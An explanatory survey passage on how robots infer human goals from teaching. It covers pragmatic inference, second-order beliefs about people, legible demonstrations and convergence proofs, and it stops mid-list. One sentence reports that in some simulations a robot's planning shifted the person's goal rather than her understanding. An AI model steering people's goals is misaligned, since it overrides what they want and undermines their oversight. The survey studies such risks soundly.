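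Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, brought this shared understanding into the assistance game. It creates a problem of infinite regress. The teacher chooses an action based on how the robot will interpret it, but the robot's interpretation depends on how she chooses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoided the regress by letting a fictional coordinator give both players matching policies. Fisac and colleagues instead looked for a rule of interpretation that is consistent with the behaviour it produces. Their teacher chooses her action by

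P(teacher's action | θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(state, robot's belief, both players' actions; θ))

The robot uses this formula as the likelihood in Bayes' rule. Q is the reward the pair can expect if θ is true. Q depends on the robot's new belief, because a robot that understands the teacher helps her more. But the new belief also depends on Q, through the likelihood. The researchers therefore solve for both together, working backwards from the last step of the task.

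Unlike the teacher in Ho and colleagues' model, this teacher wants a good outcome for the pair and informs the robot only as far as that helps. The model also assumes that she knows what the robot currently believes, or can infer it from the robot's behaviour. Her Boltzmann noise is meant to account for errors in her estimate of the robot's beliefs.

The researchers tried the method in a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes and toast but no spinach. Salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. The teacher and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. In one example, the teacher wants soup but the robot initially believes she wants salad, and she waits on her second turn.

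A literal robot assumes that the teacher acts as if the robot already knew her goal. When she waits, it does not change its mind, because someone who wanted salad might also wait and leave the spinach to the robot. A pragmatic robot sees the same behavior and reasons that if she had wanted salad, she would have added spinach to make that clear. It concludes that she wants soup and finishes the recipe.

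Fisac and colleagues then calculated how often the pair would make the right meal with four possible recipes.

| Teacher's reliability | Teacher acts as if alone, literal robot | Pedagogic teacher, pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Never mistaken | 71% | 100% |

Pairing a teacher who teaches on purpose with a robot that expects it helps a lot when the teacher is fairly reliable, but little when the teacher is unreliable, because the robot can't tell a signal from a mistake. The comparison changes both the teacher and the robot, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the robot interpreting the teacher's actions as deliberate teaching. The teachers were also simulated and behaved exactly as the robot expected.

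More than one rule can be consistent. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a teacher who wants the robot to fetch a red or a blue object and has a red button and a blue button to press. Pressing red for the red object is consistent, but so is pressing red for the blue object, provided that the teacher and the robot both expect it. People tend to settle on matching the colors, but both rules satisfy the equations.

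Some conventions are less obvious than matching colours. In one of Malik and colleagues' kitchen games, the teacher wants either a sandwich or soup, and both recipes contain bread and meat. In the optimal solution, she adds tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here it lets the robot infer that she doesn't want soup. The robot could make the wrong inference if she did nothing for another reason, such as answering her phone.

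### Four levels of reasoning and a ceiling on belief

Finding a fully consistent rule requires planning over all the beliefs the robot might come to hold, which is too slow for most tasks. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that in some games the players can stop after a few levels of reasoning:

1. A person acts alone and picks whatever is best for her goal.
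2. A literal robot assumes that it is watching this person, and updates its belief by Bayes' rule.
3. A pedagogic teacher anticipates the literal robot's response and picks the action that will lead to the best joint result.
4. A pragmatic robot assumes that it is watching this teacher.

In their block-building example, the teacher and robot have already stacked two blocks. Each will add one more, and the teacher goes first. She wants either a wide shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or an L, which needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect one −1. The two goals give the following payoffs.

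| Teacher's block | Robot's block | Reward if she wants the wide shape | Reward if she wants the L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | Side | 2 | 0 |
| Side | Top | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Side | 0 | 2 |
| Top | Top | −2 | 0 |

Suppose she wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a prior probability of only 0.2. She places a block at the side. A faultless person working alone would always do this for the wide shape, and would do it half the time for the L, because either block could come first. The literal robot's belief in the wide shape becomes

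0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 2(0.2)/1.2 = 0.33

Another side block now has an expected reward of 0.33 × 2 = 0.67, and a top block has 0.67 × 2 = 1.33, so the robot places its block on top and completes the L. If she had started with a top block, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the L and would have completed it with a side block, so she gets the wrong shape whatever she does.

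Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit on the robot's belief an inference ceiling. It arises when an action that is optimal for the true goal is also optimal for another. If a person working alone has k optimal actions for the true goal and m for the other, and b is the prior for the true goal, the belief can reach at most

m × b / (m × b + k × (1 − b))

The ceiling applies even to a faultless person, so assuming a more reliable one does not raise it. In the block task, the ceiling is 2b/(1 + b), which is below one half whenever b is below one third. The researchers call the literal robot incorrigible in this range, meaning that the teacher cannot correct it.

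The pedagogic teacher breaks the tie between the two ways of starting an L. She expects the literal robot to make some mistakes, say with β = 1. After a side block, it would add another side block with probability 0.34. After a top block, it would infer the L with certainty and mistakenly add another top block with probability 0.12. If she wants the L, starting at the side is therefore worth 2 × 0.66 = 1.32 on average, and starting on top is worth 2 × 0.88 = 1.76. If she wants the wide shape, starting at the side is worth 2 × 0.34 = 0.68, and starting on top is worth −2 × 0.12 = −0.24.

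A faultless teacher would start on top for the L and at the side for the wide shape. The pragmatic robot expects this, so when it sees a side block, its belief in the wide shape goes from 0.2 to 1. It adds another side block, and the teacher gets the shape she wanted. The same reasoning works for any prior between 0 and 1.

### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this solution is optimal if the game meets two conditions. No action can be best for more than one goal, so that each best action identifies a single goal. Signaling the goal must also leave the pair able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Their algorithm checks both conditions in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

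Many tasks fail at least one of these conditions. The paperclip teacher, for instance, had to give something up to signal. Each goal also needs its own signal, so the teacher needs at least as many actions as there are goals. This is possible with two shapes but not with the 10⁴⁰⁰ houses in the Minecraft game.

The proof also assumes that the teacher is almost perfectly rational. In the block task with a prior of 0.2, the pragmatic robot's belief after a side block is only 0.31 if the teacher's β is 1, but it rises to 0.71 at β = 5 and 0.95 at β = 10.

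The literal robot she imagines must be less reliable, because its mistakes are the only reason she prefers to start the L on top. If it had a β of 10 instead of 1, those mistakes would be so rare that her own β would have to exceed about 545 before the pragmatic robot favoured the wide shape. This need not be a problem for the calculation, since the designer chooses the imagined robot's β, but it makes the convention look less like something a person would work out for herself.

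The researchers checked their results by calculating the robots' beliefs in this small block task across a range of priors and levels of reliability. They did not test the method with people.

### What happens if the teacher is not teaching

A pragmatic robot may draw too strong a conclusion from an action that wasn't meant as a signal. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a person who isn't trying to teach is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, while a teacher would always take the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects teaching would therefore conclude that the grass is forbidden when it sees someone take the pavement, even if that person wasn't teaching.

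Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is forbidden, then sees her on the pavement. A literal robot raises its belief that the grass is forbidden to two thirds. A pragmatic robot becomes certain, because it assumes she is teaching and would have used the grass if it were allowed. If she was not teaching, this certainty is unjustified.

The opposite mistake is to interpret a real teacher literally. Milli and Dragan prove that this is never the worse of the two, in any game where both players receive the same reward. Write U for the average reward of a pair:

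U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, literal) ≥ U(not teaching, pragmatic)

Each inequality follows from a definition. The first holds because the pragmatic robot's policy is the best response to a person who teaches. The second holds because teaching a literal robot is at least as good as not teaching it. The third holds because the literal robot's policy is the best response to a person who does not teach. The proof still holds when people make mistakes, provided that their attempts to teach do not make a literal robot do worse.

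The block task shows how large the differences can be. Suppose 20% of people want the wide shape and 80% want the L, and nobody makes mistakes. The average rewards are then as follows.

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Person is not teaching | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Person is teaching | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot loses reward when a person who wants the L happens to start at the side, because it takes this as a request for the wide shape. With these numbers, it does better on average than the literal robot only if more than half of people teach. If 10% of people wanted the wide shape, more than 78% would have to teach. A designer can use the ranking to see which mistake is worse, but the choice between robots also depends on how common each kind of person is.

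Milli and Dragan then tested both robots on the paths from Ho and colleagues' experiment with coloured tiles. Each robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions a person had been given. As the proof implies, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. The literal robot also did slightly better than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, but that difference was not significant. In simulations with teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot had done better.

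One explanation is that some people in the teaching group did not teach. The model of a teacher was the better fit for only 70.0% of them, while the model of a person acting alone was the better fit for 89.7% of the other group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot was still more accurate than the literal one in that simulation, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

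A better model of people did not solve the problem. A mixture of the two models predicted the teaching group's paths far better than either alone, but a pragmatic robot that used the mixture guessed no more accurately. Milli and Dragan explain that predicting behaviour and inferring its cause are different tasks. A model may predict a path well because it captures habits that people have regardless of their reward function, and that therefore give no information about θ.

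### Whether a pragmatic robot is easier to steer

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer this objection differently. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does, even if its model of her is inaccurate, and that this gives her more control over the result. The block task supports part of this argument. With a prior of 0.2, nobody can get the wide shape from the literal robot, but a person can get either shape from the pragmatic robot by choosing where to put her own block.

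The two positions are compatible. Milli and Dragan compare average rewards when a person's behaviour is fixed, while the 2026 paper considers what she could achieve if she chose her actions with the robot in mind. The literal robot has a higher average with people who do not teach because it gives everyone an L, which satisfies the 80% who want one and fails the rest. A person who wants an L but gets a wide shape from the pragmatic robot can start on top next time, whereas a person who wants the wide shape cannot get it from the literal robot by changing her actions while its prior stays the same.

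However, the example is weak evidence for pragmatic inference. The pragmatic robot adds a side block in both cases, to finish the wide shape after a side block and to finish the L after a top block. A robot that always placed its block at the side, without inferring anything, would be just as easy to steer. The general claim about inaccurate models also goes further than the paper's results, which all concern a person who teaches the way the robot expects.

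Milli and Dragan's proof is the more general result, and their data are a good reason not to assume that people who try to teach will follow a model of teaching. But those data come from recorded paths. The participants never saw what the robot had concluded, so they could not correct it or learn how it interpreted them, and steering depends on that feedback. The literal reading looks like the safer default for a robot that learns from recordings, but the question is still open for a robot that works with the same person every day.

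Milli and Dragan suggest building simpler robots that people find easier to teach. Malik and colleagues began testing the pragmatic approach with people in a pilot study they call "very preliminary". It gave some encouraging evidence that people do teach when they work with a robot, and that a robot trained to expect teaching can make better use of it than one trained with ordinary IRL.

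## When the teacher is wrong about the robot

In most of the models so far, the teacher has an accurate picture of the robot. She knows which doors it will open, what it currently believes, or how it will interpret a lesson. Real people often have to guess, and a wrong guess changes what their actions mean.

Suppose the teacher thinks the robot is too weak to lift a box of books, so she carries it to the study herself. If the robot assumes that she knows what it can do, it will infer that she likes carrying boxes and leave the next one to her. She then never sees it lift anything, so neither finds out about the mistake. To avoid this, the robot needs a second-order belief, which is a belief about what she believes about the robot.

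### A model of the robot in the teacher's head

The interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, is a POMDP whose states include models of other agents. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, used a simplified version to describe a person moving near a robot. This version is an MDP from the human's point of view, with her reward function R, except that each state pairs a state of the world, s, with a model of the robot, m. The set of these interactive states is IS = S × M.

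The human and the robot can both see s, but m is only in the human's head. It is her idea of how the robot chooses its actions, and she plans as if it were true:

Q(s, m, aᴴ) = sum of P(aᴿ | s, m) × [R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ) + γ × (expected V(s′, m))] over all robot actions aᴿ

V(s′, m) is the largest Q-value the teacher can get in the next state. Two people with the same reward function can therefore act differently if they expect different things from the robot.

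The human is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. After watching her for several steps, the robot works out which model she probably holds:

P(m | path) ∝ P(m) × (product of P(aᴴ | s, m) over all her steps)

This assumes that she does not change her mind about the robot along the way. If the robot does not know her goal either, it infers both together:

P(m, θ | path) ∝ P(m, θ) × (product of P(aᴴ | s, m, θ) over all her steps)

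Adding up the results over all the models m gives the robot's belief about θ alone.

In the box example, suppose a delivered box is worth 3 to the teacher. Carrying it herself subtracts 2 if she dislikes carrying and adds 1 if she enjoys it. If she leaves the box for the robot, she expects 3 if she thinks it can lift the box and 0 if she thinks it cannot. The four combinations of preference and belief start out equally likely, and then she carries the box.

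| Her goal | Her belief about the robot | Q-value of carrying | Q-value of leaving it | Probability of carrying | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes carrying | Can lift it | 1 | 3 | 0.119 | 0.047 |
| Dislikes carrying | Cannot lift it | 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 0.285 |
| Enjoys carrying | Can lift it | 4 | 3 | 0.731 | 0.285 |
| Enjoys carrying | Cannot lift it | 4 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.383 |

A robot that assumes she knows its strength uses only the two "can lift it" rows. Its belief that she enjoys carrying rises from 0.5 to 0.731/(0.731 + 0.119) = 0.86. A robot that considers all four rows raises that belief to 0.285 + 0.383 = 0.67. It also raises its belief that she underestimates it from 0.5 to 0.67. The difference matters more as the evidence builds up. After she has carried five boxes, the first robot is 99.99% sure that she enjoys it, and the second is 84% sure.

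Her mistake also makes her actions less informative. If she thinks the robot cannot lift the box, she is only 1.3 times as likely to carry it when she enjoys carrying as when she does not. If she knows that it can, she is 6.1 times as likely. So the robot has a good reason to show her that it can lift a box. If she then leaves the next box for the robot, its belief that she enjoys carrying falls from 0.67 to 0.38.

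### Whether people's movements give their beliefs away

Brooks and Szafir tested the model on 102 people online. Each participant steered a character across a grid to one of three goals without colliding with a virtual robot in the middle. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for the participant's starting point or chased the participant. The researchers explained the robot's behaviour before each set of trials and checked that participants understood it, so they knew which model of the robot each person held.

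They used 10 participants' data to tune the reward function and the other 92 to test it. When given the person's goal, the method picked the right model of the robot from the four in 45.2% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. In most of its errors, it confused the standing robot with the one heading for a fixed point, or the random robot with the chaser. People can safely pass close to either of the first two but not the other two, so their routes seemed to show whether they felt safe more clearly than which robot they had in mind.

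Inferring people's goals and their models of the robot together worked about as well for guessing the goals as assuming that everyone treated the robot as a fixed obstacle. This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the experiment did not include a case like the box example, where either the person's goal or their belief about the robot could explain the same action. Someone walking to the left corner reveals their goal by walking left, whatever they think of the robot. The participants' beliefs about the robot were also correct.

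### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

The teacher might also guess that the robot is trying to work out what she thinks of it. She could then groan as she picks up the box, to show that she would welcome help. To interpret the groan, the robot needs a model of her model of its beliefs about her, and the nesting has no natural end. *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026) explains that each state in a full I-POMDP contains a model of the other agent, which is itself an I-POMDP one level down. Planning in an ordinary POMDP is already intractable in general, and nesting makes it harder.

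*Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (Dragan, 2017) gives two further reasons not to model people as solving the whole game. When the human and the robot want different things, the game has many equilibria, and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind. People also don't seem to make everyday decisions by solving a game.

Researchers therefore cut the regress short. In Brooks and Szafir's model, the human treats the robot as a simple rule that maps states to actions, with no beliefs. Dragan and her collaborators had a self-driving car assume that other drivers take its plan as given and choose their best response, without trying to influence it. Callaghan and colleagues keep two levels of beliefs but use them only to track what the person thinks, and do not solve the I-POMDP. The pragmatic robots of the previous section avoid the regress by looking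 for a consistent rule or stopping after a few levels.

It is unclear how much such shortcuts lose. Brooks and Szafir cite work on competitive games in which second-order reasoning helps but each further level adds less. This may not be true of a teacher and a robot, since they are not opponents.

### What each partner can do

The reverse of the box example occurs when the robot overestimates the teacher. If she never takes the heavy bottle from the shelf because she cannot lift it, a robot that assumes she can will infer that she does not want it. *Getting to Know One Another* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2020) deals with both mistakes together. It defines an agent's capability as the probability that an action the agent attempts will succeed. The robot tracks the person's goal, capabilities, and beliefs about the robot's capabilities.

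A count of successes and failures represents the teacher's estimate of each capability. Suppose her first impression of the robot's skill at picking up sweets is worth one success and one failure, which gives a probability of 0.5. If the robot actually always fails, then after she has seen three failures the count is one success and four failures, and her estimate is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

The robot also earns a "calibration" reward when the teacher's estimate of its chance of success is close to the true one. This reward is the smaller of the estimated and true success probabilities plus the smaller of the estimated and true failure probabilities. In the example it rises from 0 + 0.5 to 0 + 0.8. The reward encourages the robot to show what it cannot do, which it can do without dropping anything, for example by hovering over the sweets without picking them up. To avoid the regress, the researchers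 assume that the teacher follows a fixed policy.

In their experiment, 28 people each worked with a Fetch robot to collect the items on a shopping list that only the person could see. The person could not pick up a corrosive cleaner, and the robot could not pick up small sweets. Half of the yellow cups were faulty, and the robot was better than the person at choosing good ones. Half of the participants worked with the new robot, and the rest worked with one that inferred the shopping list but had no model of either partner's capabilities. Each pair played five rounds with different lists.

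The researchers excluded four people who failed a consistency check. Among the remaining participants, pairs with the new robot earned significantly more reward over the last three rounds. These participants also said they trusted the robot more (p = 0.037). The trust result is weak evidence, because the other three survey questions showed no significant difference. The robots differed in two ways, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of knowing what the person can do from the benefit of correcting the person's beliefs about the robot.

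### A teacher who is still getting used to the robot

Counting successes and failures is a tidy way to learn, and people may not learn like that. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, had their robot learn from data how people learn. They write the person's internal model at time t as mₜ and assume that it changes according to some unknown function f of what the person has seen and done:

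mₜ₊₁ = f(m₀, all states up to t + 1, all actions up to t)

The model m might describe how a robot arm responds to commands. At each moment the person is Boltzmann-rational given the current m, even if m is wrong. The researchers represent f by a neural network and train it to maximize the probability of real learners' recorded actions. This training would normally require solving a new planning problem each time m changed. They avoid that by approximating the movement with linear equations and the reward with a quadratic one, because the best action then has a known formula.

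The robot then treats m as part of the state of the world and plans how to change it. Its reward has two parts:

−(distance between m and the truth)² − (distance between the executed command and the person's command)²

The first part encourages the robot to teach, and the second encourages it to interfere as little as possible. In simulations, two kinds of artificial learner corrected their models much faster with this robot's help than alone. The robot usually stopped intervening once they understood it, but it kept trying to teach a learner that ignored small errors.

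In the study with people, 12 participants provided data on how they learned, and 10 others tested the result. Participants used hand gestures to steer a Jaco robot arm around a diamond-shaped path. The arm had an artificial bias that made it drift to one side. In the teaching condition, the robot averaged its own command with the participant's and began by exaggerating the drift so that people would notice it. Participants' commands came significantly closer to the best ones than when they practised without the robot's help.

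However, the participants did not feel that they had improved more or understood the arm better. The researchers suggest that participants had too little time with each version, since each attempt lasted about a minute. All the participants had technical backgrounds. They also knew the path they were supposed to follow, so the study shows that a robot can help people learn faster how it moves, but not that the robot then learns more about what people want. In some of the simulations, the same kind of planning changed the person's goal instead, which is more worrying.

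### Feedback on what the teacher did not see

A teacher can also be wrong about what the robot has done. Suppose she hears the box arrive in the study but cannot see whether the robot scraped the wall. A clean delivery is worth 4 to her, and one that scrapes the wall is worth 0. If she thinks the robot scrapes the wall on one trip in four, she will rate the delivery 0.75 × 4 = 3. A robot that knows it did not scrape the wall might take 3 as the value of a clean delivery. If it knew what she believed, it could calculate the correct value of 4 from her rating.

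*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) generalises this calculation. It defines a "human belief model" that links two functions, the value of what an AI system really did and the score a person gives after seeing only part of it. However, many belief models fit the same scores. One can always construct a model that links the two functions correctly, but only by assuming the values the system was supposed to infer.

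### Behaviour that explains the robot

The robot can try to correct the teacher's mistakes instead of working around them. One way is to act so that she can tell what it is doing. Dragan describes a robot arm reaching for one of two bottles. The most direct path to the right-hand bottle starts out much like the path to the other one. If the arm swings further to the right than it needs to, its path is less efficient, but people work out its goal sooner.

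To plan such a movement, the robot assumes the person uses inverse reinforcement learning on it, then chooses the behaviour that would give the person the strongest belief in its true goal or reward function. Huang, Held and colleagues apply this in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* to a self-driving car that has to show passengers how it trades off safety against speed. A cautious car and an aggressive one may drive alike on an empty road, so the car shows passengers traffic situations in which the two would drive differently, such as a merge where it has to pull in ahead of another car or brake and go behind.

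An exact observer would rule out every reward function for which the car's path was not optimal. People can't judge paths that finely, so the researchers tried several models of a less exact observer. In a user study, examples chosen with one of these models helped people predict the car's behaviour significantly better than examples chosen for an exact observer. The other models did no better than the exact one. Results were best when the examples also covered every strategy the car might use.

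People may find this kind of inference hard even in simple settings. In one experiment in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), participants saw part of another agent's route and generally struggled to guess where it was heading. The researchers predicted these guesses better when they assumed that people expect imperfect rather than optimal behaviour.

### Demonstrations that surprise people

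What a demonstration teaches also depends on what the viewer expected to see. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot for which crossing mud is as bad as taking three extra steps. The robot first takes a two-step detour around some mud, so the viewer learns that it avoids mud, but not how long a detour it would take to do so. The viewer may now expect it to avoid mud however long the detour. The robot therefore chooses a place where the detour would take four steps, and goes straight through the mud. The viewer can now tell that, for the robot, crossing mud is as bad as taking between two and four extra steps.

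The robot finds such demonstrations by tracking the reward functions consistent with what the viewer has seen. It samples some of them and works out the route each would lead the viewer to expect. It then picks the demonstration that would rule out the most reward functions. The older method compares each demonstration with routes that differ from it by one wrong action, whether or not anyone would expect them.

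The researchers compared the two methods in an online study with 216 people, four of whom they excluded as outliers. Participants watched demonstrations in three simple games and then predicted the best route in new situations. On the easy tests, people who had seen the surprising demonstrations got 83% correct, compared with 90% for the older method. On the hard tests they got 44% correct, compared with 37%, although this difference was only just significant (p = 0.048). Overall there was no significant difference, and people found that the surprising demonstrations took more effort to understand.

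The drop in easy-test scores came from only one version of the method. Half of the participants in each group saw demonstrations that introduced the features of the reward function gradually, while the rest saw all the features from the start. Among participants who saw the surprising demonstrations, those with the gradual version scored 91% on the easy tests and the others scored 75%. The gradual version also led to the highest average on the hard tests, 45%, but took the most mental effort. The researchers suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected, which is consistent with these results.

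### Questions that show what the robot has learned

In all these demonstrations, the robot already knows its own reward function. A robot that is still learning the teacher's reward function has to show her an estimate that keeps changing. The robot's questions may already give her good evidence of that estimate, because they suggest what it is unsure about.

Suppose the robot is putting away dishes and has learned to stack them, but does not know how high to carry them. The most informative question might compare a low path that ends with stacked dishes and a high path that leaves them scattered. The robot would learn about height from the answer, but the teacher would think it had not yet learned to stack. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) proposes choosing questions that avoid this impression.

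They summarise what the robot has learned by a list z, which contains the average and the standard deviation of each feature of the paths it would currently choose. They assume that the teacher expects the robot's questions to resemble z:

P(question | z) ∝ exp(−(distance between the question's own averages and deviations and z)²)

If the robot always stacks the dishes but varies the height, its averages might be 0 for distance from the stack and 0.5 for height, with deviations of 0 and 0.3. A question whose two paths both stack the dishes, at heights of 0.2 and 0.8, matches these values exactly, so the exponential is 1. If one path instead leaves the dishes a distance of 1 from the stack, the average and deviation for distance both become 0.5, and the exponential falls to exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.61.

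The misleading question would exactly match a robot unsure about both features. Suppose the teacher starts out thinking the two kinds of robot are equally likely, and the formula has the same scaling constant for both. Her probability that the robot has learned to stack falls to 0.18 after three misleading questions, or rises to 0.82 after three questions of the other kind.

The robot picks the question that maximises

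expected information gain + λ × (teacher's belief in the true z)

As the robot learns, the first term shrinks towards zero, so the robot asks questions less to learn and more to show what it knows.

Two studies, each with 10 people and a Fetch arm, compared this method with one that maximised information gain alone. In the first, participants found the new questions easier and more revealing, and were about equally satisfied with what the robot learned under either method. In the second, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants noticed this with the new questions, but with the purely informative ones they were unsure whether the robot had learned anything. In another task, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions, but they stopped after about six of the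 new questions, and answered all 12 of the purely informative ones without ever trusting the robot to work alone.

The samples are small, but the last result matters in practice because half of the teacher's answers would have been wasted. If the robot is confidently wrong, however, both options would show the same mistake, so the teacher could see the problem but could not correct it by choosing between them.

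### Telling the teacher what she has missed

In two papers from 2026, the robot directly addresses the teacher's mistaken beliefs about it. In Callaghan and colleagues' experiment, people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as "red in bin 1, blue in bin 2, green in either". The cards also varied in shape, number and fill, so placing a card with red ovals in bin 1 might teach the learner that ovals go there. A teacher who is thinking about colour may not notice this, and may keep sorting red and blue cards without ruling out the other explanations.

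The learner holds several models of the teacher, some with biases of this kind, and gives more weight to those that predict the teacher's moves. When the teacher seems to misjudge what the learner knows, the learner adds an "understanding statement" to its usual feedback. For example, it might say that the teacher seems to want it to know that the rule is about shape, but that it could still be about fill.

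Thirty-five people took part, and the researchers analysed data from 30. To make the comparison fair, learners without a model of the teacher also gave two statements at a time, either at random moments or when the full model would have. People chose significantly more informative cards when teaching the learner with the full model, and they found its feedback more useful.

*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2026) studies a teacher whose picture of the robot is out of date. Suppose there are eight equally likely ways to set the table. On Monday, the teacher's partner gives the robot a lesson that rules out six of them, which provides log₂(8/2) = 2 bits of information. The teacher was out, so she repeats the lesson on Thursday, and the robot learns nothing from it.

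In this method the teacher chooses the comparisons herself. Because she knows the answer, she can choose one that rules out more than half of the possibilities, which exceeds the one-bit limit on the robot's own two-way questions. In simulations, a teacher who knew exactly what the robot had learned needed about half as many rounds. When four teachers took turns without seeing each other's lessons, they lost part of this advantage.

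When the teacher is wrong about what the robot knows, the robot can recover some of the loss by showing her a comparison it has already learned. Mirenzi and Admoni compare two ways of choosing one. The first picks a comparison that summarises the robot's average belief. The second estimates what the teacher thinks the robot knows and picks the comparison that would correct her most. In an illustration with two features, the teacher's picture of the robot's knowledge is 2 bits out of date. The second method corrects all 2 bits, and the first corrects 0.68.

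The researchers then had 101 people take turns teaching the robot with a simulated second teacher. The robot ended up closer to the true reward function with the targeted comparisons than with the summaries or no statements. But when they counted only the improvement from people's own lessons, the comparisons were better than no statements and no better than the summaries. This may be because the robot had to guess what people thought it knew. It assumed that they drew the same conclusions from each lesson as it did and remembered everything it showed them.

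## What convergence can be proved

Most of the evidence so far comes from a limited number of rounds with particular teachers, many of them simulated. A convergence proof covers every teacher and task that meets its assumptions. But researchers use the word "convergence" for at least four different results:

- The robot identifies the reward function, up to changes that make no difference to behaviour.
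- The pair's behaviour becomes nearly as good as a stated benchmark.
- The teacher and the robot reach an equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing policy alone.
- An optimisation algorithm reaches a stationary point, where the slope of the function it is optimising is zero.

A robot that has identified the reward function can plan well in new tasks, but a robot can also behave well without identifying the reward function. For example, Kleine Büning and colleagues' no-regret proof holds even if the robot remains unsure which of several reward functions is correct, as long as they lead to equally good policies. A proof of convergence to an equilibrium or a stationary point guarantees less, because neither has to be good for the teacher.

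### Equilibria that leave both players worse off

Suppose the teacher and the robot have half an hour before guests arrive. They can move the sofa or tidy the shelves, but if they start on different jobs, they will finish neither. Both receive the same reward.

| | Robot moves sofa | Robot tidies shelves |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher moves sofa | 4 | 0 |
| Teacher tidies shelves | 0 | 1 |

Moving the sofa together and tidying the shelves together are both equilibria. If the robot and the teacher are both tidying, whoever switches alone lowers the reward from 1 to 0, so they may keep tidying even though moving the sofa together would earn 4.

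Communication can get stuck at a poor equilibrium in the same way. Suppose the teacher wants coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4, and can press a red or a blue button. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot ignores the buttons and always brings coffee, the teacher has no reason to prefer either button. If she always presses red, the robot learns nothing, and coffee remains its best guess. The average reward is then 0.6, but it would be 1 if they both used a different button for each drink. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's one-round solution avoids this problem under its conditions because it is an optimal equilibrium.

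Players in equilibrium also reveal little about what would happen if they both acted differently. A robot that sees two people tidying can infer that neither would gain by going to the sofa alone, but not how much reward they would get from moving it together. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) proves that a reward function that fits one observed equilibrium can create new equilibria that the real game does not have. If players adopt one of these in the real game, one of them may be able to gain an amount of order 1/(1 − γ) by changing policy alone. This is the largest possible order, because the total discounted reward is itself of that order.

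Freihaut and Ramponi's remedy is to observe players whose Boltzmann-like mistakes lead them to sometimes try every action. In simple games, the reward functions inferred from such players created no new equilibria in which everyone acts without randomness. Freihaut and Ramponi also treat the noisy equilibrium as unique, but it is unique only when there is enough noise. In the sofa game with β = 1, the only equilibrium has each player choosing the sofa 98% of the time. With less noise, at β = 5, there is another equilibrium in which each player chooses the sofa less than 1% of the time.

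Even with noisy players, an observer can generally recover only each action's reward averaged over the other player's actions. Freihaut and Ramponi show that more is possible if the reward is a sum of two parts, one for each player's action. The sofa game's reward can't be split this way, because it is 4 or 1, depending on the job, when the players do the same job and 0 when they do different ones.

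### A proof for a very general game

One convergence argument covers a much wider class of games than those described so far. In these games, each player has its own observations and does not directly see the other's actions or observations. Only the human sees the reward. The robot starts with a prior over reward functions that includes the true one, and maximises the average reward under its current beliefs.

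Each player treats the other as part of its environment and learns about that environment by Bayes' rule. Its prior must therefore give some probability to the environment it is actually in, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when both players learn. If the robot's prior covers only simple partners, it excludes a human sophisticated enough to learn about the robot. The human's prior can fail in the same way.

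The argument avoids this problem by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. It answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. The environments that a computer could simulate with this device include players who reason about the same class of environments, so both players can have a grain of truth. No real computer has such a device, so the result concerns what is possible in principle.

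The robot uses Thompson sampling, which means that it draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as though that environment were the true one, and then draws again. The argument makes two assumptions about the human:

- **Optimality in the limit.** In every environment in the class, the expected gap between the value of her policy and the best possible value shrinks to zero.
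- **Teachability.** If the robot misjudges the value of any policy by more than ε infinitely often, then she also falls short of her best possible value by more than ε infinitely often. In other words, she could have gained by correcting the robot.

The proof then has three steps:

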